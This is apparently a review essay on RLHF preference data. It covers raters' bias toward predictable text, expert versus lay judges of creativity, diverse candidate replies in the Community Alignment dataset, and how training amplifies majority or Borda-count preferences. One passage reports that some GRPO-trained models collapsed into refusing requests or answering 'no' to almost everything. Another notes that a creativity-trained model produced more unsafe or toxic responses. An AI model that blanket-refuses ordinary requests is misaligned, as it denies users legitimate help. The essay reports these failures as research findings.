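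Training hardly changed the same models' judgements of which story was better. On the best estimates, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the researchers couldn't rule out growth of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2 slightly preferred predictable stories before any of this training, and about as much afterwards. Zephyr had no such preference.

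The estimate from HelpSteer implies that human raters' choices shift by about 14 percentage points for each unit of average log-probability per token, compared with 5 to 7 points for OLMo-2's judges. The comparison is rough because the raters scored the helpfulness of everyday replies, while the models compared short stories. The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so a dislike of predictable text could cancel out a liking for the trained versions' better writing. Models with 7 billion parameters may also judge differently from the much larger ones developers use to produce labels.

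Directly asking judges to reward originality may not help. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether each version could tell a story from a copy with its words shuffled. Every version passed when asked which text was better, but only the two untrained versions passed when asked which was more creative. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the shuffled text as more creative 87% of the time.

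## Whether the taste for originality depends on who is rating

The HelpSteer estimate of typicality bias is a single average for about 200 American raters, and it could hide large differences between them. If some raters reward unusual text and others avoid it, a developer could get more original output by hiring different people. Testing this requires a measure of originality, and low probability under a base model isn't a good one.

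### Measuring originality

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both novel and appropriate. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to short expressions within a text. An expression is creative if it is surprising or otherwise original, makes sense by itself, and fits the passage around it. In a condolence message, "Grief keeps its own calendar, so ignore ours" arguably meets all three criteria. "Grief staples the moon to Tuesday" is more unusual but makes little sense.

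Software can measure only the first part of this definition well. N-gram novelty measures how rare a text's word sequences are in a large collection of writing. Saakyan and colleagues calculated it from the trillions of tokens used to train the open OLMo models. It resembles HelpSteer's typicality measure but uses direct counts instead of a neural network's estimates.

Other measures use distance in meaning, calculated from numerical representations of texts or words. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the words of a response range in meaning, then takes the absolute difference from other responses to the same prompt. A response with an unusually narrow range therefore also counts as novel.

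People can judge both whether a text is novel and whether it is appropriate. They may mark individual expressions, as Saakyan and colleagues' readers did, or score whole works. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, a standard method in creativity research, judges score works independently and without a rubric, and researchers average the scores. The case for the method's validity assumes that the judges are experts, so its results depend on who is rating.

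### Rare wording and creative wording

Saakyan and colleagues hired 26 professional writers to closely read 100 passages of about 400 words each. Half came from fiction in *The New Yorker* and half from two OLMo models. The writers judged expressions that software had highlighted and could mark others they found creative. Including a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the study collected 8,618 judgements of highlighted expressions.

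The odds that a writer would call an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of n-gram novelty, a measure of how rare its wording is. But writers still judged expressions in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time, and a quarter of the expressions they judged creative were less rare than average. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which consists of common word sequences. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very rare but didn't make sense in context.

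The 91% figure makes n-gram novelty look worse than it is, because creative expressions are uncommon in any text. The writers found only 7% of the highlighted expressions novel. If 7% of expressions were creative and all of them fell in the rarest quarter, 72% of that quarter would still not be creative.

In the human passages, rare expressions fitted their context as well as common ones did, but in OLMo-2's passages, each standard deviation increase in rarity lowered the odds of fitting by about 38%. A rater who marks down a model's rare phrases might therefore accept equally rare phrases from a good novelist.

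### Novelty in expert and crowd preferences

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether novelty predicts which of two texts people prefer. They had GPT-5 mark the novel expressions in each text and the ones that didn't fit. They compared the resulting scores with 450 choices by expert writers and 450 by visitors to LMArena.

Experts were more likely to choose the text with the higher novelty score, with an odds ratio of 1.88. If two texts were otherwise evenly matched, a one-step difference on the researchers' novelty scale would raise the chance of an expert choosing the more novel one from 50% to 65%. For the crowd, the odds ratio was 1.24, which would raise the chance to 55%, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

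This is only weak evidence that experts value novelty more. The gap between the groups is 0.42 on the statistical model's logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.28, so chance could easily have produced it.

The two groups also judged different material. The experts compared passages by trained writers with passages by models, while the crowd compared replies from two models. If the human passages contain more novel expressions and the experts prefer them for other reasons, novelty will predict the experts' choices even if they don't care about it. A preference for human writing couldn't affect the crowd's choices in this way because they saw only model replies.

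Crowd members were less likely to choose texts with more ill-fitting expressions (odds ratio 0.77), while the experts' choices showed no such pattern. Professional writers would probably also mind phrases that make no sense. GPT-5, which scored the texts, was poor at finding such phrases, so it may have missed the ones that bothered the experts.

### Experts and novices as judges of creativity

Psychologists have compared experts and novices more cleanly by having both rate the same works. For *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked 205 students to write a short science-fiction poem modelled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems' creativity from 1 to 6.

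The students' and poets' average scores for each poem had a correlation of only 0.22. Inconsistent rating explains little of this disagreement, because averaging over so many students made their scores very stable. Correcting for the remaining noise in both groups raises the correlation to about 0.24, so the students' average opinion was mostly unrelated to the poets'.

The poets also seemed harsher, with a mean score of 3.1 compared with 4.5 for the students. But that comparison is unreliable because the paper lists an average student score of 6.88 for one poem, which is impossible on a six-point scale. A different scale wouldn't affect the correlation.

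The groups agreed much more about fiction. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* by Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), ten writers and a group of students rated short stories that other students wrote in ten minutes. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.71, and their mean scores differed only slightly. The researchers had expected novices to do better with stories because most people know fiction better than poetry. Familiarity may therefore matter more than professional status, and someone who reads many detective stories can probably recognise a stale plot without a degree in writing.

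Training might also bring novices' ratings closer to those of experts. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study by Dollinger and Shafran (2005) in which five people with backgrounds in psychology first practised on drawings that experts had scored. Their ratings of 20 other drawings then correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with those of five artists. The study was small and had no untrained group for comparison. If the result holds for text, a company could change its labels by giving raters scored examples, without hiring different people.

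However, people may not prefer the work they find most creative. A student may consider a poem highly creative and still choose a plainer one for a birthday card. These studies show that groups can disagree about which works are creative, but they don't show which group would choose the more creative work.

### Evaluators who mark novelty down

People who say they value creativity may still react badly to it. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) tested this in *The Bias Against Creativity* with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words. Participants pressed the same key for words such as "novel" and words such as "poison", and the researchers compared their speed with their speed on the opposite pairing.

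The first experiment had 73 participants. Some learned that they might receive extra money from a random lottery, which made them feel uncertain. They associated bad things more with creativity than with practicality, while the other participants showed the reverse. When asked directly, both groups rated creativity about as positively as practicality.

In the second experiment, 140 students wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that problems have several. They then rated an idea for a running shoe that adjusts the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot. Those who had argued for one solution rated its creativity 5.06 out of 7, compared with 5.76 for the others. The implicit bias explained only about an eighth of this gap.

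The participants were assigned at random, so their backgrounds can't explain the difference. The same person may reward originality in one setting and not in another. Mueller and colleagues suggest that looking for the single best option can trigger the bias against original ideas. Preference labelling also asks raters to choose the best option, but the participants in these experiments didn't compare model outputs, and the second experiment used only one idea.

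Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied experts making a real decision. A US medical school invited proposals for research on endocrine disease, and 142 of its researchers each scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The organisers assigned proposals at random and hid the applicants' names. Boudreau and colleagues assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal and measured its novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

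After adjusting for the authors' records and other features, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The drop came mainly from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, so these experts seem to have liked moderate novelty.

Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, but closeness didn't change the penalty for novelty. The study comes close to comparing how much weight different groups give to novelty when rating the same items, and it found no difference. All the evaluators were accomplished scientists, though, so it can't show how lay people would have scored the proposals.

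The penalty may not be a bias, since highly novel proposals may really have had poorer prospects, as Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge. A new combination of keywords can be a good idea or an unworkable one, just as a rare phrase can be a good metaphor or nonsense. The analysis of novelty also used only 689 of the 2,130 scores, which is roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. That is a small sample for estimating the effect of a trait that varies only between proposals.

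### Why expertise favours novelty only sometimes

The expert writers and the medical researchers had different tasks. A reader can see at once whether a metaphor works, and little is lost if it doesn't. A reviewer of a research proposal has to predict whether an untested idea will succeed, and a mistake wastes money. Expertise helps people notice both clichés and what could go wrong with a plan, so it makes original prose more attractive to them and original plans less attractive.

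If this explanation is right, expert raters would make a model's fiction more original but could make its medical or engineering advice more conventional. Conventional advice might be what users need, since a patient with an ordinary infection is usually better off with the standard treatment.

How researchers present the task also affects what "original" means to a rater. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, had 72 people with science or engineering degrees rate solutions to design problems for originality, cleverness, rarity and distance from everyday ideas. Half first saw three example solutions with scores. In this group, distance from everyday ideas was less closely related to originality, and cleverness appeared to matter more, although this change wasn't significant. The examples didn't make the ratings noticeably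 more accurate. Two companies could therefore ask similar experts to reward originality, but present the task differently and get labels that favour different kinds of text.

### Evidence across cultures

There is little evidence on whether cultures differ in their taste for originality, and most of it doesn't concern text. Kaufman and colleagues cite studies from 1968, 1977 and 2002 that found high agreement among expert judges from different cultures when they rated art. Shared training could explain this, so ordinary raters from those cultures might not agree. Agreement about art is also weak evidence of how raters in Brazil and India would judge an unusual condolence message.

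Ismayilzada and colleagues collected creativity ratings in several languages, which could help fill this gap, but they have so far trained models only on the English data.

### Human raters and model judges

One recent finding seems to contradict the idea that human raters favour conventional text. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, 2025) compared human votes on 5,000 Chatbot Arena queries with verdicts from six model judges. They assumed that people and models respond to the same underlying quality, and estimated which features of a reply make the models' verdicts differ from the human ones. All six judges gave creative and engaging replies less credit than people did. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 and about four times as large for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

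The result only compares people with models, so it doesn't rule out typicality bias. People could reward creativity more than models do and still prefer the more predictable of two equally good replies. The comparison also used a language model's ratings of creativity, which the researchers had combined with ratings of how engaging the reply was, so a lively reply in familiar language could score well.

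The raters matter here too. Maia Polo and colleagues note that many visitors to Chatbot Arena come to play with the models, while nobody had told the model judges to value creativity. Paid contractors working from guidelines might rate more like the model judges. On technical queries, the gaps between people and models were not significant, but there were fewer of these to test.

Model judges may also resemble some human raters more than others. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs of replies. Three model judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. If experts do value originality more than crowdworkers do, a company that replaced them with model judges could lose some of that preference without noticing. Jha didn't test whether originality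 contributed to the difference.

### Training on creativity ratings

Developers can also ask raters to judge creativity directly. Ismayilzada and colleagues gathered more than 200,000 human-written responses to over 30 creativity tests, such as one that asks for unusual uses for an object. At least two people had rated each response. From the English data, the researchers made 42,058 preference pairs, with the response rated more creative labeled as preferred.

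Their training method modifies DPO. Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight, while theirs multiplies the loss on each pair by

λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

where the scores describe the winning response and the λ values set how much each one counts. If only novelty counts, a pair whose winner scores 0.9 has three times the influence of one whose winner scores 0.3. The method can't reverse a label, however. When raters reject an original response in favour of a cliché, training still pushes the model towards the cliché, only less strongly.

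The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Even with ordinary DPO on the creativity ratings, these models produced more novel, diverse and surprising responses than GPT-4o and two other commercial models, and the weighted versions usually scored higher still. This suggests that preference training doesn't have to make output conventional if the raters are asked to reward creativity. However, the automatic tests favoured the new method because they used the same measures of novelty, diversity and surprise as its training.

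People also preferred the new models when asked which response was more creative, but the evidence is limited. The study had 320 comparisons on four prompts, about 16 for each of the 20 pairings of models. The version that also rewarded quality did slightly worse than the one that didn't. The researchers also noticed more unsafe or toxic responses, including to harmless prompts.

This experiment can't show whose taste the models learned. The researchers removed raters whose scores seemed uninformative and trained only on responses on which all the raters agreed. They acknowledge that this may have hidden real disagreement. If poets and students disagree about poems as much as they did in 2008, the poems they disagreed about would be missing from the data.

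### A separate typicality weight for each group

To find out whether the taste for originality depends on the rater, researchers could give each group its own typicality weight, α_g. If t is a reply's average log-probability per token and q is its quality, the chance that rater i in group g prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + (α_g + u_i)(t_A − t_B))

The term u_i lets individuals differ from their group. Every group should judge the same pairs. The replies in each pair should be equally good, which removes the quality term.

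Trained readers may consider a cliché a defect, so matching stories on overall quality scores would remove the preference the test is meant to detect. A better test would match them on correctness, coherence and fit, as assessed by people outside the groups being compared.

One group could also appear to have different tastes only because its raters answer more carelessly. Researchers could check for this by adding pairs in which one reply is clearly wrong. If lay raters show a weaker preference both for typical text and for the correct reply, carelessness may explain both results.

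Whether the taste for originality depends on who is rating would matter a great deal for recruitment. The table shows how much training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more typical of two equally good replies, for different pools of raters. It assumes that lay raters give that reply the 0.35 advantage in reward estimated from HelpSteer.

| Experts' reward for the typical reply | All lay raters | Half lay, half expert | All experts |
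|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, the same as lay raters | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 0, no preference | 33 | 5.7 | 1 |
| −0.35, a preference for the unusual reply | 33 | 1 | 0.03 |

If experts and lay raters favour typical text equally, hiring experts won't make the model less conventional. The developer would have to adjust the reward to offset this preference, or change the instructions or the training objective. If experts have no preference for typical text, replacing half the lay raters with experts would remove most of the effect. If experts prefer unusual text, using only experts would push the model strongly towards rare replies, which could be as unwelcome as clichés. These preferences may also differ by task, so a company might need experts for stories but not for emails.

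No published study appears to have estimated these weights. Marco and colleagues came closest. They built statistical models of individual readers that included each story's log-likelihood under a Llama model, a measure of typicality. But they recorded only how much this feature helped predict a reader's choices, not whether the reader liked or disliked predictable text. Their experts and lay readers had also mostly read different stories.

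Several existing datasets can't support the test. Jha points out that each PRISM conversation has only one rater, and that HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters. Zhang and colleagues collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and told them to follow their own opinions, which makes their dataset promising for comparing countries. Researchers would have to compare only replies that people in several countries had judged. They would also have to use one language, because a base model's probabilities for Italian and English text aren't directly comparable.

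MultiPref is the best available source for comparing experts with crowdworkers, since both groups labelled every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, so there is real disagreement to explain. If one group preferred the more typical reply 59% of the time and the other 55%, detecting the difference would take about 2,400 independent judgements per group. MultiPref has almost 21,000 labels from each group. That might be enough even if only a quarter of the pairs could be matched on quality, provided the labels came from a reasonably large number of people.

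## How the outputs shown to raters limit what they can express

Hiring different raters changes the labels only if the replies shown differ in ways those raters care about. For instance, when a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a religious rater can't express a preference for spiritual comfort if all four replies are secular. Zhang and colleagues, who give this example, collected the Community Alignment dataset to address this problem.

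The Bradley–Terry model makes the loss exact. Let a reply's score be q + θs, where s is 1 if the reply offers religious comfort and 0 if it doesn't, θ is how much raters value that comfort, and q covers everything else. The difference between two replies' scores is

(q_A − q_B) + θ(s_A − s_B)

If both replies are secular, the second term is zero, so the probability of each label doesn't depend on θ. No number of such labels can reveal θ, even from a perfectly representative pool. A reward model might still learn something about θ from other prompts, such as a request for a prayer, but those labels wouldn't show whether it applies to people who didn't ask for one.

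### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues first ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged replies to everyday requests, wrote the replies they would have wanted, and voted on one another's. Two value dimensions stood out. Both come from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

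- **Traditional or secular-rational:** religion, family ties, authority and national pride at one end, and reason and individual choice at the other.
- **Survival or self-expression:** economic and physical security at one end, and autonomy, diversity and political participation at the other.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, 15,000 in total. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts in a language of their country and chose one of four replies to each. One was the default reply from Llama 3.3 70B. To get the other three, the researchers asked the same model for replies reflecting different perspectives on a value dimension, then picked one for each end of the dimension and a balanced one. For a prompt about a three-day trip to New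 York, the survival reply was limited to famous landmarks and well-known restaurants, while the self-expression reply included underground music venues in Brooklyn.

Of the 60 prompts, 18 concerned the first dimension and 24 the second. The other 18 concerned individualism or gender roles and were left out of the main analysis. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices on its prompts, excluding any where they picked the default reply.

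Scores varied widely within each of the five countries, with a peak near "balanced", and the spread looked much the same in all five. World Values Survey questions cover God, abortion and national pride, whereas these prompts were about things like dinner, budgets and wedding speeches. For requests like these, recruiting raters in more countries may add little to the variety of values found within one.

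The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. They used GPT-4o to label whether each answer leaned further towards one end than the balanced reply did. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 80% of the survey's English replies on the first dimension and 89% on the second. Nearly all the models' English scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

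Zhang and colleagues' best-known figure is that the models' English responses match only 41% of human preferences. To calculate it, they took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The 41% is therefore a share of people, not of choices. Someone who fell just short on one dimension counts as unmatched.

### How much of the spread is real?

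Individual scores rest on very few choices. An American participant would have seen about six prompts on the first dimension and eight on the second. Americans picked the default reply 61% of the time. If that rate was the same on all prompts, an American participant would have made about two other choices on the first dimension and three on the second. The models' scores average over all 18 and 24 prompts. Even if people and models chose in the same random way, people's scores would be about three times as spread out as the models' scores.

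Random choices could also produce a figure close to 41%. If people with no preferences chose among the three alternatives at random, their average over two choices would be at or above the midpoint in 6 of 9 equally likely cases, and over three choices in 17 of 27. Multiplying these gives a 42% chance of reaching the midpoint on both dimensions. The comparison depends heavily on where the lowest model scores lie, which the paper doesn't state. If they are slightly above the midpoint, only about 12% of random choosers would score that high on both dimensions.

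Participants weren't choosing at random among all four replies, or they would have picked the default 25% of the time. Their choices among the other three could still contain a lot of noise, including answers from people with no real preference. Researchers could check this by testing whether half of each person's choices predict the other half, but the paper doesn't report such a test. This noise doesn't affect the finding that the models lean one way, because random variation would scatter their scores on both sides of the midpoint.

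Zhang and colleagues left the default reply out of people's scores because it usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, so counting it would often have given people two replies from one end and only one from the other. But leaving it out means that a person's score can misrepresent what they usually chose. Someone who picked the default on four prompts and the traditional reply on two would get a score of 0, the most traditional possible. If the four defaults counted as secular-rational, the score would be 0.67.

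When the researchers put the default choices back in, scores shifted towards self-expression. Many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and scores on the other dimension stayed balanced, so the variety doesn't depend on excluding them. The 41% figure would probably be higher with the default choices included, but the paper doesn't report it.

The default won 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. A typical model reply therefore suits many people better than these alternatives do, but a large share in every country wanted something else. The gap between the United States and India is the clearest difference between countries in the survey. Different tastes could explain it, but so could translation or less careful answers, since India's figure is the closest to chance.

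Raters may have chosen some default replies simply because they were more useful. When a user asked for keyboard shortcuts, the default reply listed several, while the self-expression reply listed none and asked what kind of workflow the user wanted to create. A person who wanted shortcuts would choose the default reply whatever their values.

### Getting different replies onto the screen

Developers usually fill a candidate set by sampling replies independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies to the survey prompts this way and counted, for each end of the two dimensions, how many sets included a reply from that end. Averaged across models, 15% of sets contained a traditional reply and 30% a survival one. More randomness didn't reliably raise these shares, because different words can express the same values.

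They propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely to join the same set. They asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The request didn't name the two dimensions, yet the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose to 53%. If every independently sampled reply had the same chance of being traditional, the original 15% would mean that about 4% of replies were traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent replies per prompt to reach 60%.

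GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" varied more when it wrote four together than when four were sampled independently. The independent replies all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Of the four written together, one offered to talk through the task the user was avoiding, another suggested working on it for just five minutes, and a third remarked that life isn't all about productivity.

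### What models learned from each kind of set

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters for training by using the opening prompts from PRISM (5,463 for training and 608 for testing) with three kinds of candidate replies. The first kind were independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the second were PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third were Llama replies generated together so that they would be diverse.

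This experiment used GPT-4o instead of human raters. From every set of candidates, it chose the reply that best fitted a single target value, such as "traditional". It also judged the results by comparing each trained model's replies with the original model's. The design isolates the effect of the candidates because the simulated rater always applies the same criterion.

The researchers adapted Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in four ways. They put ten preferred replies in the prompt, fine-tuned on preferred replies, or followed that fine-tuning with DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. The table shows how often the adapted model's replies fitted the target value better than the original's, averaged over the four values and two model sizes. 50% means no change.

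| Method | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Replies written together by one model worked better than replies from 21 different models. The models resemble one another too closely for extra ones to add much. Zhang and colleagues cite similar evidence from Jiang and colleagues (2025), who collected 26,000 real open-ended prompts and found that different models often gave very similar answers.

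The diverse sets gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. They helped even with values the models already favoured. For the smaller model, DPO towards secular-rational values succeeded 53% of the time with independent samples from one model and 70% with the diverse sets. The formula predicts this, because a model can't learn to be more secular from four equally secular replies.

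Zhang and colleagues write that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from ordinary candidate sets. That is too strong, since the three training methods reached 60% to 65% for survival values with PRISM's original replies. The GRPO results also need care, because the researchers often used a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model when training on the ordinary sets. With lighter penalties, some models had collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. Where the penalties were equal, the diverse sets still gave better results. For traditional values, the larger model reached 62% with independent samples and 79% with the diverse sets.

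Once the labels include comparisons with a rare kind of reply, a modest preference among raters can be enough to make it common. If 4% of a model's replies are traditional, multiplying their odds by 24 would bring them to half. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, that takes a reward advantage of about 0.32, which corresponds to raters choosing the traditional reply 58% of the time.

### The Community Alignment dataset

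Zhang and colleagues used the same method to collect preferences from real people. They announced almost 200,000 comparisons in 2025 and, after a second round of collection, reported a total of 233,319 at a conference in 2026. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among one default reply and three that Llama had written together. In later turns, Llama wrote all four replies together.

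At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters disagree. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. These explanations can show that a rater wanted something none of the four replies offered.

Recruiting a balanced pool was harder than varying the replies. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education. All raters needed some English because the instructions and explanations were in English.

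The choice of prompts also limits the data. The researchers excluded mental and emotional health, physical health and politics when they generated the shared prompts. A prompt like "I'm struggling with a loss" would probably have counted as mental and emotional health. Raters could bring up grief in their own conversations, but different raters wouldn't usually have judged the same replies there.

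### Diverse replies or stereotypes?

A "traditional" reply written by a model is only an approximation of what traditional people want. In the survey, the traditional reply to a question about how mitochondria became part of human cells credited "the divine hand" and attributed the idea that mitochondria were once free-living organisms to ancient wisdom. That idea comes from modern biology, and a religious biologist might well prefer the plain scientific answer. The survey would record this choice as secular-rational, although the choice doesn't show what kind of reply the biologist would want after a bereavement.

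Raters may reject a reply because it expresses their view badly, but the label won't show why. If the only religious reply to a grieving person is a clumsy sermon, many religious raters will pick a secular one, and the reward model will be trained as if they disliked religious comfort. Including a poor religious reply can therefore do more harm than including none, because the resulting labels misrepresent what these raters prefer.

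It is unclear how often this happens. For the Community Alignment dataset, the researchers told Llama not to begin replies with phrases such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective", but a reply without such a phrase may still be stereotyped. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models exaggerate group differences when asked to judge as a member of a group, which gives some reason for concern. But the request for diverse values doesn't name a group, and many of the resulting replies, such as those about procrastination, are ordinary advice with different priorities.

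As a check, researchers could put some of the replies that pilot participants wrote beside the model's versions and see whether religious raters choose the human-written ones more often. To get more variety, Zhang and colleagues suggest generating replies in other languages and translating them. When they asked a small Llama model for an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia, it emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saved time in Hindi.

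### The same limit on originality

Raters can't reward an original reply they aren't shown. If every story in a candidate set is about a woman called Elara who vanishes, a panel of poets can only choose the best Elara story. In the formula, s can also stand for how unusual a reply is, and θ for how much raters value that. When all the replies are equally conventional, the poets' labels contain no information about θ.

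Training can make this worse, because developers usually sample candidates from the model they are improving. A base model tells the rarest of the three coffee jokes 10% of the time, so the chance that it appears among four independent samples is 34%. After training with γ = 2, the chance falls to about 8%, and with γ = 5 to about 1 in 2,000. Raters who love that joke could have saved it in the first round of labelling, but by the next round they would hardly ever see it. Lanchantin and colleagues' method of rewarding the rarest good reply has the same weakness, since someone has to sample a rare reply before training can reward it.

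Asking a model for several different replies at once should help here too, as it did when models wrote lists of jokes. But Zhang and colleagues measured values rather than originality, so their training results don't show that a model would become more inventive. If the only unconventional story in each set makes no sense, even raters who want originality will vote against it, and the model will learn to avoid unusual stories.

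## How labels from a mixed pool become one model's behaviour

Showing raters a wide range of replies lets them disagree, but ordinary training combines their labels into a single model's behaviour. If raters split 60/40 between two kinds of reply, the model trained on their labels usually won't produce them in that proportion.

### How a slight majority takes over

Suppose 60% of labels favour the secular condolence message, A, over the religious one, B. The fitted difference in their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. By the closed-form solution for RLHF, training multiplies the base model's odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β). If the base model writes the two equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the trained model writes A 98% of the time. If the developer had recruited raters in the opposite proportion, the model would write B 98% of the time.

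In effect, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the trained model would write A, again assuming it started from equal probabilities.

| Labels favouring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

A larger β reduces the majority's influence, but it also keeps the trained model closer to the base model. If the base model writes A four times as often as B and 60% of labels favour B, the trained model still writes A 73% of the time with β = 1, but only 6% of the time with β = 0.1. Neither setting is neutral, because β = 1 favours the secular raters and β = 0.1 favours the religious ones.

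Stopping training early works much like raising β, because the model starts from the base model's probabilities and moves away gradually. This matters particularly for DPO when each pair has only one label, because the loss on that label keeps falling as the model favours the chosen reply more strongly. Several labels split 60/40 on the same pair would limit this, but with a single label the limit has to come from conflicting labels on similar pairs or from ending the training.

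Amplification also makes chance in recruitment matter more. If 60% of the population prefers one message, a random pool with an effective size of 31 raters would mostly prefer the other about one time in eight. The developer would then train a model that usually writes the message that is less popular in the population.

A minority's taste for originality can disappear in the same way. If a fifth of the labels come from writers who prefer the unusual story 59% of the time, and the rest come from raters who prefer the typical story 59% of the time, the trained model writes the typical story 90% of the time with β = 0.1.

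These figures assume perfect optimisation and only two possible replies. A real model could write a third message that suits both groups, and the scores may change if the user mentions that the colleague is devout. The calculation applies most directly when the prompt gives no clue about whose preference matters.

### Why the reward model counts average wins

With three or more replies, the highest-scoring reply may not be the one that most raters prefer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a single reward model fitted to mixed raters ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average chance that it beats a reply drawn at random from the list, counting a draw of itself as a tie. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

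Their proof includes an example with ten raters and three replies. Each rater picks the reply they value more, and the table shows those values.

| Raters | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One rater | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

A beats both B and C by six votes to four, and B beats C by nine to one. The Borda counts are (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 for A, (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative and A has the highest average value. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives B a score about 0.15 higher than A's. With β = 0.1 and equal base probabilities, the trained model would produce B about four times as often as A.

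B wins because it does so well against C. If C made up less than a quarter of the outputs shown to raters, A would come first, even though no rater had changed their mind about A or B. So the candidate set affects the result even when it contains every reply that raters care about.

The proof assumes a fixed list of replies, unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each reply any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's point that elections have separate candidates, whereas a language model's possible outputs form a vast space and the model changes as developers collect data. The Borda result therefore predicts a reward model's general tendencies better than its exact scores.

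Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, even when raters disagree, the reward model ranks replies by average value if raters' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every reply. The ranking can go wrong when a minority cares a great deal about one kind of reply. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's labels makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly disadvantages the students who need them.

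Collecting more labels of the same kind can't establish which reply is better on average. Suppose everyone values reply A at 0. In one population, half the raters value reply B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is 1 and it is better than A. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1 and it is worse. Both populations split 50/50 between A and B, so no algorithm that uses only these comparisons can distinguish them.

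Borda counting also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the six raters who prefer A falsely placed B below C, A would overtake B. Paid contractors who don't know how others are voting have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users on a public voting site might try it.

### How much average value training can lose

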